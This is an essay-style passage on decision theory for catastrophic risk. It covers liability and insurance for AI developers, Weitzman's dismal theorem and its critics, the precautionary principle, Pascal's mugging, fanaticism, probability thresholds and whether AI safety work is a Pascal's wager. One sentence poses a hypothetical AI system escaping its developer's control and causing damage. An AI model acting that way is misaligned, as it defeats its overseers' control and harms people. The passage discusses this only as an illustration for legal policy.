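Trout acknowledges in a footnote that a government can't pay after an extinction either. For that risk, the fee is a tax on danger. If the laboratory had to pay $14.2 million for each expected death, it would in effect apply the price test to itself, and the quality of its decision would depend on the accuracy of the estimated probability. The Truth Serum rewards sincerity, but the experts in the 2022 tournament were presumably sincere, and their estimates of the probability of extinction by AI still differed a hundredfold.

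The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using the courts instead. As Trout describes the idea, a developer whose AI caused a modest harm would pay punitive damages if such harms were correlated with an uninsurable catastrophe. For example, if an AI system escaped its developer's control and did $1 million of damage, a court could add a sum for the much greater disaster the developer had risked. Trout objects that this might violate the constitutional right to due process, that such warning accidents may be hard to find, and that juries would estimate the correlation inconsistently. Developers might then decide that investing in lawyers would protect them better than investing in safety.

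Weil's proposal depends on a small accident happening before the large one, while Trout's requires a believable estimate of the probability before any accident has happened. In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommends compulsory private insurance for the losses that insurers can bear, partly because it would give insurers a reason to study the risks. Trout proposes this in addition to regulation, not as a replacement for it.

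### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman took insurance reasoning much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that when nobody can say how bad a disaster might get, there may be no limit to the share of its income that a risk-averse society should give up to avoid it. He called this result the "dismal theorem" and thought it might also apply to a few dangers besides climate change, including strangelets, pandemics and "runaway computer systems".

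The theorem combines strong risk aversion with a fat tail. Economists often assume that people are more risk-averse than the square-root curve implies, and Weitzman's calculations use a curve on which utility is minus one divided by consumption. Suppose the homeowner with $400,000 has this curve and faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss. To avoid the risk, the owner would pay up to about $1,200 if the loss would leave $100,000, $114,000 if it would leave $1,000, and $399,000 if it would leave $1. An owner who might be left with nothing would pay everything, even if the chance were one in a trillion.

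The fat tail comes from uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. Suppose the possible outcomes follow a bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, an outcome six standard deviations below the average has a probability of about one in a billion. If they have to estimate the width from ten observations, the probability is about 1 in 10,000, because the curve may be wider than they estimate. More observations help, but no finite number makes the tail thin, and there are hardly any observations of extreme disasters.

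On Weitzman's curve, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption falls to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. The average value of an extra dollar is therefore finite only if each further tenfold fall is less than a hundredth as likely as the one before. In his model, the probabilities eventually shrink much more slowly than that, so the average is infinite and no policy that guarantees an extra dollar in the future can look too expensive.

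Weitzman did not believe that anyone should pay an infinite amount. He set a floor under consumption by assuming that people put a finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, as they do on avoiding their own deaths. If that value is V and the probability of catastrophe is p, his equations imply that society would give up a share Vp / (1 + Vp) of its consumption to remove the risk. With a V of 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the share is about 1%. The last column below applies this formula to the laboratory's corrected risk, using the world's output of about $120 trillion a year as a rough measure of consumption.

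| Value of avoiding catastrophe (V) | Share given up to avoid a 0.5% risk | Amount given up to avoid a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | $12 billion |
| 1,000 | 83% | $120 billion |
| 10,000 | 98% | $1.2 trillion |

Weitzman considered 100 a rough estimate for a single life and thought the value for civilisation was presumably much higher. At 100, the laboratory's decision is very close, because the world would pay only slightly more than the experiment's $10 billion value. The $14.2 million in the price test gives a figure nearly ten times higher because it reflects American incomes. The laboratory's calculation doesn't involve infinity because it concerns one defined disaster with a stated probability, so the theorem matters less here than it does to someone who can't state the probability.

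### Objections to the dismal theorem

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of risks do not meet. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), illustrates how strange the theorem's assumption about utility is. Under Weitzman's original utility curve, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of an impact were a decimal point followed by a million zeros and a one.

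Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail isn't enough to produce the result. If each tenfold fall in consumption were 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the tail would still be fat, but the average value of an extra dollar on Weitzman's curve would be finite. In two databases of past economic disasters, Nordhaus found no tail fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is some evidence about depressions and wars, but little about the end of civilisation, because only surviving societies could keep such records.

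In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compares two probability curves for global warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the fat-tailed curve gives a 1.7% chance of more than 20°C and the thin-tailed curve about 1 in 22,000. In his simple model, an extra dollar is worth on average 13 times as much under the thin-tailed curve as it would be without warming, and its average value under the fat-tailed curve is infinite. Pindyck then caps the value of an extra dollar, which makes the average finite however fat the tail is.

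If the value stops rising once warming reaches 20°C, the averages are 13 for the thin-tailed curve and 21 for the fat-tailed one. If it stops rising at 8°C, they are 12 and 11, so the thin-tailed curve justifies spending slightly more, because moderate warming is more likely on that curve. Pindyck is right that a fat tail does not by itself justify higher spending.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman had already accepted that economists can easily remove the infinity. But he complained that the answer then depends on where they put the cap, about which they know almost nothing. The figures from Pindyck's model support him, as does the table above, in which the share society gives up ranges from a third to nearly everything. Weitzman wanted economists to admit to politicians that their cost-benefit analyses of climate change could not give a robust answer.

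In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorts the criticisms into three kinds. One is that the theorem is irrelevant to policy. These critics argue that even if the first dollar sent to the future has infinite value, society need not send everything, because once it has saved something, consumption can't fall to zero and another dollar has only finite value. Millner answers that this works only if the savings are sure to survive the catastrophe, and that when a policy's benefits are uncertain, the total amount worth paying can be unlimited. Another kind of criticism rejects the fat tail, and Millner thinks extensions of the theorem can meet those objections too.

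Millner thinks that only the criticism of the utility curve succeeds, and it leaves society to decide how bad a catastrophe would be. Asking people may not settle this. If 999 people in 1,000 value V at 100 and the other person values it at a million, the average is about 1,100, eleven times what it would be if everyone had answered 100. Millner shows that, in some cases, society can value a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though every individual's valuation is finite.

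### Ruin and the precautionary principle

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject putting a price on protection against extinction. They argue that extinction is ruin in the gambler's sense, a loss after which nobody can play again, and that any small risk of ruin becomes a near-certainty if people take it often enough. If humanity ran a one-in-a-million risk of extinction every year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". They add that permanent harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

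Lundberg's model shows a condition missing from the first argument, which is that repeated risks lead to certain ruin only if the risk does not fall fast enough. The fire insurer risks ruin every year, yet it has at least a 99% chance of never being ruined, because its reserve usually grows and the danger shrinks. Similarly, if humanity's yearly risk began at one in a million and halved each year, the total risk over all time would be below two in a million. The argument is therefore strong against a policy of accepting every small risk because it is small, but weak against a single experiment.

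The claim that extinction would be an infinite harm is also doubtful, since humanity will die out eventually and an early extinction would take away only a finite number of years.

A common objection is that the rule forbids too much. Nothing is completely safe, and someone who refused all risk of death could never cross a road. Taleb and colleagues reply that their rule covers only systemic harms, which can spread through the whole world. One pedestrian's death doesn't cause other deaths, and may make other pedestrians more careful. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident stays local and engineers have studied it extensively. They also exempt vaccines. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants and reach almost everyone through processed food.

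This makes the rule much narrower, but someone still has to decide which harms are systemic. Weitzman reached the opposite conclusion about the same crops, arguing that countless genetic changes have already occurred in nature over millions of years, so an artificial gene is unlikely to outcompete what survived. Taleb and colleagues also trust nature's long record, but they think it covers only small changes that natural selection tests locally, not putting a fish gene into tomatoes and planting them everywhere at once. A general rule about ruin can't settle this disagreement about biology.

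Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. The argument that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have already caused similar collisions on the Moon relies on the same reasoning. If the laboratory's experiment has no counterpart in nature, the rule would stop it whatever the benefits, unless scientists were nearly certain that it was safe. This would apply to a risk of one in a billion as well as one in a million. The laboratory's physicists would say that a risk of one in a billion means they are nearly certain of safety, and a regulator who disagreed would have to name a smaller probability.

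## Deciding whether a probability is too small to count

The laboratory could ask for a negligibility threshold instead of accepting a ban on every risk of ruin. If the probability of extinction fell below the threshold, the decision would ignore it, no matter how many people would die. Regulators already use such cut-offs for small dangers. Some philosophers also want a threshold because, without one, anyone who describes a large enough disaster seems able to dictate what everyone else should do.

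### Pascal's mugging

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on the existence of God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics often reply that many gods are possible, including one who rewards only atheists. If every possible god offers something infinite, the offers arguably cancel out.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even the vastly smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion threes high. Someone who finds the threat absurd might give it a probability written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill a Bible, and then a 1, but multiplying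 3^^^^3 by that probability hardly makes the number smaller.

Giving complicated stories lower probabilities doesn't always prevent enormous stakes from dominating the calculation. Yudkowsky considered a formal version of this rule, under which each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Because a few symbols can describe an immense number, the stakes can still grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would not have paid the mugger, but he could not find a principle that justified refusing, and he worried that an AI programmed to multiply probabilities by stakes would pay.

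*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, but a much lower chance that the man would bring back 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

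The mugger wins because he can choose the reward after Pascal has stated the probability. If the laboratory counts only people alive today, nobody can raise the stakes this way, because their number is fixed at 8.2 billion. The experiment passes the price test at any risk below one in 12 million. The case is more like the mugging when an assessor adds future people, because someone can always imagine a larger future.

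### From a sure good to a long shot

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also defines a negative form, in which any sure loss is better than some tiny chance of a large enough loss. Extinction risk usually involves the negative form, which resembles ordinary caution. In Russell's example, a woman with a slight cough misses her mother's birthday party because she might have Covid and her grandfather will be there. But a fanatic accepts no lower limit on the probability.

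*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower chance, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

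The argument also works with other numbers. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain, but can make repeated trades that each multiply the number of lives by ten and lower the chance of success by 1% of its current value. The first trade gives a 99% chance of saving ten people, and the second a 98.01% chance of saving a hundred. After 1,375 trades, the chance of success is 0.99^1,375, or just under one in a million, so the donor will almost certainly save nobody.

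In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, a donor who prefers the last gamble to the sure rescue is reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, and a donor who refuses one of the trades is timid. At some point, a timid donor would not accept a 1% fall in the chance of saving lives in exchange for any increase in the number saved, even a trillionfold one.

The donor could also accept every trade but still prefer the sure rescue to the last gamble. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Such a donor would pay a little to exchange the last gamble for the sure rescue, and could then go through all the trades again. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the general pattern, in which someone foresees every choice in a series and still spends money only to get back what they had at the start. Beckstead and Thomas mostly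 set this option aside and examine the drawbacks of recklessness and timidity.

The last gamble in the donor's sequence offers 10^1,375 lives, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even the 10^52 future people in Bentham's Bulldog's argument would allow only 52 trades, which would leave a 59% chance of success. Someone who accepts only 1% reductions therefore never reaches a tiny probability with numbers of that size. But a donor who would halve the chance of success to save ten times as many people needs only 20 trades to reach a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^20. For extinction, the practical question is how much probability people should give up for each tenfold increase in the stakes.

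### Distant planets and ancient civilisations

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that it is absurd. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results weaken the objection, but they also cast some doubt on the intuition that each of the devil's trades is a good one.

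Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern events that a decision cannot affect. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* explains a related argument that needs only arithmetic. Suppose someone must choose between creating one happy life for certain and a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet that nobody on Earth can influence has an unknown number of inhabitants. If the gamble would succeed, the planet is empty. Otherwise it has between 1 and 10 inhabitants, and each of these numbers has a probability of 9%. The table gives the chance of each total, counting the lives in both places.

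| Total number of lives | Chance with the sure option | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble is clearly better in this table, because it only moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. If the planet is irrelevant to a choice on Earth, the gamble must also be better when the planet is left out. The same reasoning applies to a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives, and to smaller chances of larger numbers. Anyone who rejects such gambles must either let uncertainty about a distant planet affect a decision on Earth or deny that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one is an improvement.

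Wilkinson makes a similar argument about the Indus Valley civilisation, whose history is poorly known. If opponents of fanaticism are uncertain in the right way about how well life went there, they have to prefer a long shot to a sure good, even though they know they would no longer prefer it if archaeologists discovered the truth, whatever it was. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

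Russell answers that the general principles behind these arguments lead to contradictions. In one game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game creates 2 lives if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. A worse game has the same odds but always creates one life fewer. Playing the better game on Earth and creating the same number of lives on a distant planet should therefore be better than playing the worse game in both places. But an extra coin toss can link the two worse games. If it lands heads, the game on Earth creates one life, and the game on the planet creates twice as many as the better game, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. Each still has the odds of the worse game, but together they always create as many lives as the two copies of the better game. The principle that distant places are irrelevant would then make one option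 better than the other, even though both always create the same total.

Russell shows that the principle behind the Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. Together with the rule that moving probability to better outcomes is an improvement, it implies that fanaticism is false. The contradiction about distant planets disappears if the principle covers only gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes, and this narrower principle still supports fanaticism. Russell doubts that there is a good reason to accept the narrower principle but not the general one, and does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Any realistic assessment of extinction can list a finite number of outcomes, so the narrower principle is the one that applies to the laboratory. But an intuition about distant places is harder to trust once we know that it fails in other cases.

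One problem with fanaticism is that it leads back to Pascal's wager. Someone who would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a larger one should also give it up for the same chance of something infinite. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that a fanatic would in practice have to keep looking for slight differences in the probability of infinite value, since it would be "suspiciously convenient" if they always cancelled out. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops a new mathematical way to compare infinite quantities, but points out that large finite values cause similar trouble, so the solution may lie elsewhere.

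A person can also accept neither fanaticism nor its complete rejection. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. The case for fanaticism, however, needs more contentious assumptions. Tarsney therefore suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow themselves to have no preference between some long shots and some sure goods. This avoids the paradox, but it gives a government no way to choose between such options.

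### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714. Later in the century the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man will die within a day, a risk such men normally ignore. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's.

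Buffon's threshold allows the laboratory to ignore its corrected risk of just over one in a million and go ahead with the experiment, while Monton's requires it to count the risk and cancel. A threshold of one in a million would produce the strangest result, because the risk would count in full, but a slightly more careful safety report could bring it just below the threshold and reduce the expected deaths counted from 8,200 to none. For risks below one in 12 million, none of these thresholds makes a difference if only living people count, because the experiment passes the price test anyway.

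Nicholas Smith, another defender of thresholds, argues that people cannot state probabilities with unlimited precision, so any usable rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore anything below 1 in 10,000, they should also be allowed to ignore 2 in 10,000, then 3 in 10,000, and eventually any probability.

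Monton argues from the fact that people live only once. Someone who accepts enough gambles with a high expected value will probably come out ahead, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds of one in a quadrillion. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about a person's own life, but not for moral choices, because many people make gambles that affect the world, and their results add up. This reply is less reassuring when the risk is extinction, because if thousands of laboratories take small risks with everyone's survival, the first disaster ends the series of gambles, and the benefits of the other experiments can't make up for it.

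Beckstead and Thomas also note that if every possible outcome has a probability below the threshold, a person who ignores all such outcomes has nothing left to consider. This can happen with ordinary choices, because an outcome such as "ten more years of happy life" covers countless slightly different lives, each very improbable. They repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at either end, except to break ties.

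The repaired rule, called tail discounting, gives sensible answers when probabilities are moderate, but not when they are near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. The rule also permits many gambles with a low chance of success. Someone who refuses to give up any sure good for a 1 in 10,001 chance of a prize would have to give it up for a 1 in 9,999 chance if the prize were large enough.

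### One experiment or a thousand

Regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to deserve their attention. The usual threshold is one in a million. In the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration began to treat a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from drug residues in meat as practically zero. The best argument for such a rule is that an agency can't study every trivial hazard, and people who worried about all of them would have no time for anything else.

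But this level refers to one consumer's risk. If 340 million Americans each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting cancer from a residue, about 340 of them will get it. An agency may reasonably decide that 340 cases spread over a lifetime are too few to justify a ban. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction also gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but the deaths would all come at once and leave nobody to correct the policy.

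The philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that *de minimis* thresholds should not be part of a theory of how people should decide. If people apply a threshold to each specific risk, they may ignore something that is certain to happen. For example, a person who will certainly die tomorrow might do so in any of a million ways, each with a probability of one in a million. To avoid this mistake, people would have to find all the ways and add up their probabilities. The threshold was supposed to save them that work, which nobody has the time or information to do in general.

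Risks that each fall below a threshold can exceed it together. Suppose a government ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 laboratories each apply to run an experiment with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If the government considers the applications one at a time, it approves them all. Together, the experiments have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, or 8.2 million expected deaths. Preventing those deaths is worth about $116 trillion by the price test, but the experiments bring only $10 trillion in benefits.

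If the government considers the 1,000 applications as one programme, the risk is ten times the threshold, so it counts the deaths and rejects every experiment. The decision changes only because the government considers the experiments together. It would approve a programme of 99 and reject a programme of 101. A laboratory could also divide up a dangerous experiment. If it split an experiment with a 1% total risk into 1,000 separate sessions, each would have a risk of about 1 in 100,000, and the government would ignore the risk of every session.

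The same problem arises with reactors. Rasmussen's team estimated one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, so a regulator using Buffon's threshold could ignore the yearly risk at each of 100 reactors while expecting a meltdown somewhere about every 200 years. Assessors who multiply probabilities by losses avoid this problem. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone causes 8,200 expected deaths, and a thousand such experiments cause very nearly a thousand times as many, however the government groups them.

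A defender of thresholds can answer that the government should apply the threshold to its whole policy. That would deal with the 1,000 applications, but the government would still have to decide what the policy includes. It could count experiments of the same kind, all physics experiments, or everything that might cause extinction, either in one country this year or in every country this century. If the grouping is broad enough, the total passes 1 in 10,000 and no risk is negligible, whereas every risk is negligible if the grouping is narrow enough.

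Kosonen examines other difficulties in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a doctoral thesis on whether to ignore small probabilities. One chapter is about money pumps, and Kosonen describes one of these, the Independence Money Pump, as a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities.

In a simple version of this pump, a donor ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and holds a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the donor can either save 100 lives or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving ten million. After a win, the donor will take the gamble, because 1 in 1,000 is above the threshold and the gamble saves 10,000 people on average. Before the draw, though, the chance of winning both the ticket and the gamble is only 1 in 100,000, so the donor ignores it and prefers to save the 100. The donor will therefore pay in advance for a contract that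 forbids the gamble, but could have saved the 100 without paying by turning the gamble down.

A determined donor could escape by making a plan before the draw and sticking to it, but that would mean turning down the gamble after a win, when the donor's own rule favours taking it. Fanatics are also open to money pumps. In the coin-tossing game with unlimited prizes, a fanatic would pay to play again no matter how many lives they had just won.

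Some people object to tiny probabilities because they are unknown, not because they are small, and prefer options whose odds are known. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) argues that this preference leads to money pumps too. Earlier arguments of this kind usually assumed that people expect to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally, but this one does not. If the argument is right, an assessor can't avoid the difficulties simply by giving extra weight to the fact that nobody knows the probability of extinction.

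Even if thresholds can be defended, preventing extinction might remain just as high a priority. In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Kosonen accepts for the sake of argument that people should ignore small probabilities, which would justify refusing Pascal's mugger. Kosonen argues that the far future can still matter most, partly because the chance of extinction may be well above any sensible threshold. But a single donor's chance of preventing it may be far below the threshold, so the grouping problem returns. For example, a million donors might together have a 1% chance of preventing extinction, but each would have a chance of only one in 100 million, and none would give if they all ignored chances that small.

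### Limiting how bad a loss can be

An assessor can count every probability, however small, and instead put an upper limit on value. As the number of lives at stake grows, each additional life adds less value, and the total never passes the limit. Someone might therefore refuse one of the devil's later trades, because the prize is already so near the limit that multiplying it by ten adds little value. A limit also rules out the coin-tossing game with unlimited value, and it is consistent with standard expected utility theory. Weitzman used a similar limit to remove the infinity from the dismal theorem.

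The limit would have to be low to reverse the laboratory's decision, though. At a risk of one in a million and the usual $14.2 million per death, the experiment passes the price test only if extinction counts as no worse than about 700 million deaths. That would make a disaster that killed everyone less than a tenth as bad as 8.2 billion separate deaths. A limit of 8.2 billion deaths would rule out the enormous figures for future people, but the laboratory would still have to cancel.

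Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on value especially implausible for bad outcomes, because another year of misery doesn't seem less bad when there has already been a lot of misery. A limit also makes the value of helping people depend on distant events. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies, the universe could be so close to the limit that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

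They point out that a limit can also encourage long shots. In a society whose history seems to have been wonderful, the total seems to be near the limit already, so a small benefit to everyone alive hardly improves it. But if a conspiracy theory is right that the past was terrible, the total is far from the limit, and helping even a few people matters more. An official might therefore choose a policy that helps a few people only if the theory is true, instead of one that helps everyone if it is false.

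Kosonen's thesis adds that theories with a limit can recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some people. Suppose a gamble gives everyone an even chance of 100 extra happy days, and they all win or lose together. A safe option gives everyone 49 days. If people judge their own prospects by the average number of days, the gamble is better for each of them, because it averages 50. A planner close enough to the limit still chooses the safe option, because the planner values 49 extra days per person nearly as much as 100.

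### Giving more weight to the worst cases

In expected utility theory, someone is risk-averse if each additional good thing is worth less to them than the last. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks risk aversion can also be an attitude to how good and bad outcomes are spread across possibilities. In her theory, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. A risk-averse person might square the probability. An even chance of gaining €100 or nothing then has a weight of a quarter instead of a half, so the gamble is worth €25 instead of €50.

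This theory captures the common feeling that the worst case deserves special attention, but it doesn't rule out fanaticism. With the squared weights, a one-in-a-million chance of a gain counts as one in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas show that a large enough gain still outweighs any sure good unless utility has an upper limit.

The weights also make small risks of disaster count for more. If the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the probability that all goes well is 0.999999, and its square is about 0.999998. The disaster gets the remaining weight of about two in a million, so it counts as 16,400 expected deaths instead of 8,200, which gives a risk-averse laboratory even more reason to cancel.

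Risk aversion can have the opposite effect when someone considers the far future. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that a long future might contain immense suffering, and that a risk-averse person gives extra weight to that possibility. Suppose a future without extinction has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, and extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. If the probability of the good outcome is squared to reflect risk aversion, the value of survival becomes −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, so extinction looks better. Under this weighting, survival is better only if the chance of a good future is above about 71%.

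Few people would accept that risk aversion is a reason to welcome extinction. A defender of the theory can reply that killing 8.2 billion people would violate their rights, however good or bad the future would be, or that the probability of a good future is well above 71%. Either reply keeps the theory from recommending extinction, but the case for survival then rests on rights or on optimism about the future, and risk aversion makes that case harder to defend.

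### Doubting claims of huge influence

Another response to the mugger is that larger promises are less believable. The economist Robin Hanson suggested why in a comment on Yudkowsky's post in October 2007, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*. If one person can decide the fate of N others, then almost everyone involved is one of the N and not the person in control. So before looking at any other evidence, people should put their chance of being in control at only about one in N.

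With this penalty, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. If he multiplies the number of victims by a thousand, he also makes it a thousand times less likely that five dollars will decide their fate. Unlike a threshold, the penalty doesn't depend on how the person being mugged groups outcomes, and it comes with an explanation.

Its main drawback is that it can prevent people from learning from evidence. A claim to control the fate of 10^52 people would start with a probability of about one in 10^52. Fifty-two independent pieces of evidence, each ten times likelier if the claim is true, would raise that to about an even chance. But if the claim involved 3^^^^3 people, no evidence anyone could gather in a lifetime would be enough. Even if the mugger opened a hole in the sky and proved his powers in every way the victim could think of, the victim would still have to believe it was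 a trick.

In the laboratory case, the penalty for unusual influence has little effect when only living people are at stake. Very few people ever get to decide about an experiment that could kill 8.2 billion others, but the machine, the staff and the application form give the director very strong evidence of being one of them. The director is still uncertain whether the experiment is dangerous, and the penalty is a poor guide to physics. The penalty has more force against claims about 10^16 future lives, because people alive today would have to be among the very few whose choices matter to all the rest.

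Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more general correction in 2011. He treats an estimate of how much good an action does as a measurement that may contain a large error. He argues that a donor should combine the estimate with a prior, which is what the donor believed about such actions before seeing the estimate, and give the estimate less weight the less accurate it is.

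Suppose a donor believes that a certain sum saves one life on average, with a standard deviation of one, and then reads an estimate that a new charity can save 1,000 lives with it. If the donor's beliefs and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, the donor should give the estimate a weight of 1 / (1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the error, and give the rest to the original belief. With an error of 10 lives, the donor should expect the charity to save about 11. With an error of 1,000, the expected number is 1.001. If the claim and the error both rise to a million lives, it falls to 1.000001, so exaggeration makes the charity less attractive when the error grows in proportion to the claim.

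This is a sensible way to treat a rough guess from someone who wants money, and it gives evidence weight in proportion to its quality. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the prior is a bell curve. A donor who starts with that curve is almost certain that the sum could never save ten lives, yet the campaign to eradicate smallpox did far better than would be plausible under such a curve. If the prior has a fat tail, the donor discounts extraordinary claims much less. Choosing the prior is then as difficult as choosing a threshold, although the donor can compare the prior with the results of past projects.

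The laboratory's corrected risk is a rough estimate because it depends on an illustrative guess of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Karnofsky's method should improve estimates of this kind. If what physicists know about matter justified lowering that guess below about 1 in 12,000, the experiment would pass the price test without any threshold.

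## Comparing precautions when every option carries some risk

Thresholds, limits on value and sceptical priors all deal with tiny probabilities, so an assessor should first check whether the probability in question is tiny. People who worry about AI often reply that the probability of extinction from AI isn't. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes what people who work in AI safety said when its author asked them how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them gave a probability like one in a sextillion (10^21) and then argued that the size of the future made it matter.

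The author guesses about 1%, which is also an ordinary probability, roughly the share of Americans in prison. Someone developing a malaria vaccine would dismiss the question of whether it might kill everyone. If a technology's developers say that it might, the author thinks governments should regulate it strictly. Critics can still doubt that anyone can forecast extinction by AI, but this is a reason to question the 10% estimate rather than whether to act on a 10% risk.

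Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, refuses to justify work on existential risk by multiplying a tiny probability by a large impact. He argues that if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a better chance. He judges the chance of success for a whole line of work, not for each hour or dollar spent on it, so he sees nothing wrong with adding a little to a large effort that has a fair chance of success. He would object if the whole effort had almost no chance and its supporters used the stakes to end the discussion.

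Only people with some hope of success can use this defence. Yudkowsky later became so pessimistic about AI that one of his readers thought the comparison with a mugging had become fair. The reader suggested that the worry begins when the chance of success is around 1 in 1,000, and offered to withdraw the objection if the chance was above 1%.

### The chance that one person makes a difference

A high risk of disaster doesn't mean that any particular person can do much about it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for a wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin. The decision should depend on the chance that paying would change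 the result.

The laboratory's director can remove the experiment's whole risk by cancelling it, so the chance of making a difference equals the chance of the disaster, but for someone choosing a career in AI safety the two can differ greatly. One commenter on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* replied that people usually cite the high risk when discussing what society should do. Thornley agreed that if the risk is high, the US government can probably reduce it, but thought the same inference much too doubtful to make about an individual without argument.

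Thornley still considers an individual's chance high enough, because readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because the same chains connect those leaders to millions of other people, many of whom would give the opposite advice.

In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Robert Wiblin puts the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and points out that nobody calls volunteering irrational on principle. He guesses that a talented person who spends a whole career on a global catastrophic risk has a 10 to 100 times smaller chance of averting it, or between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1 billion.

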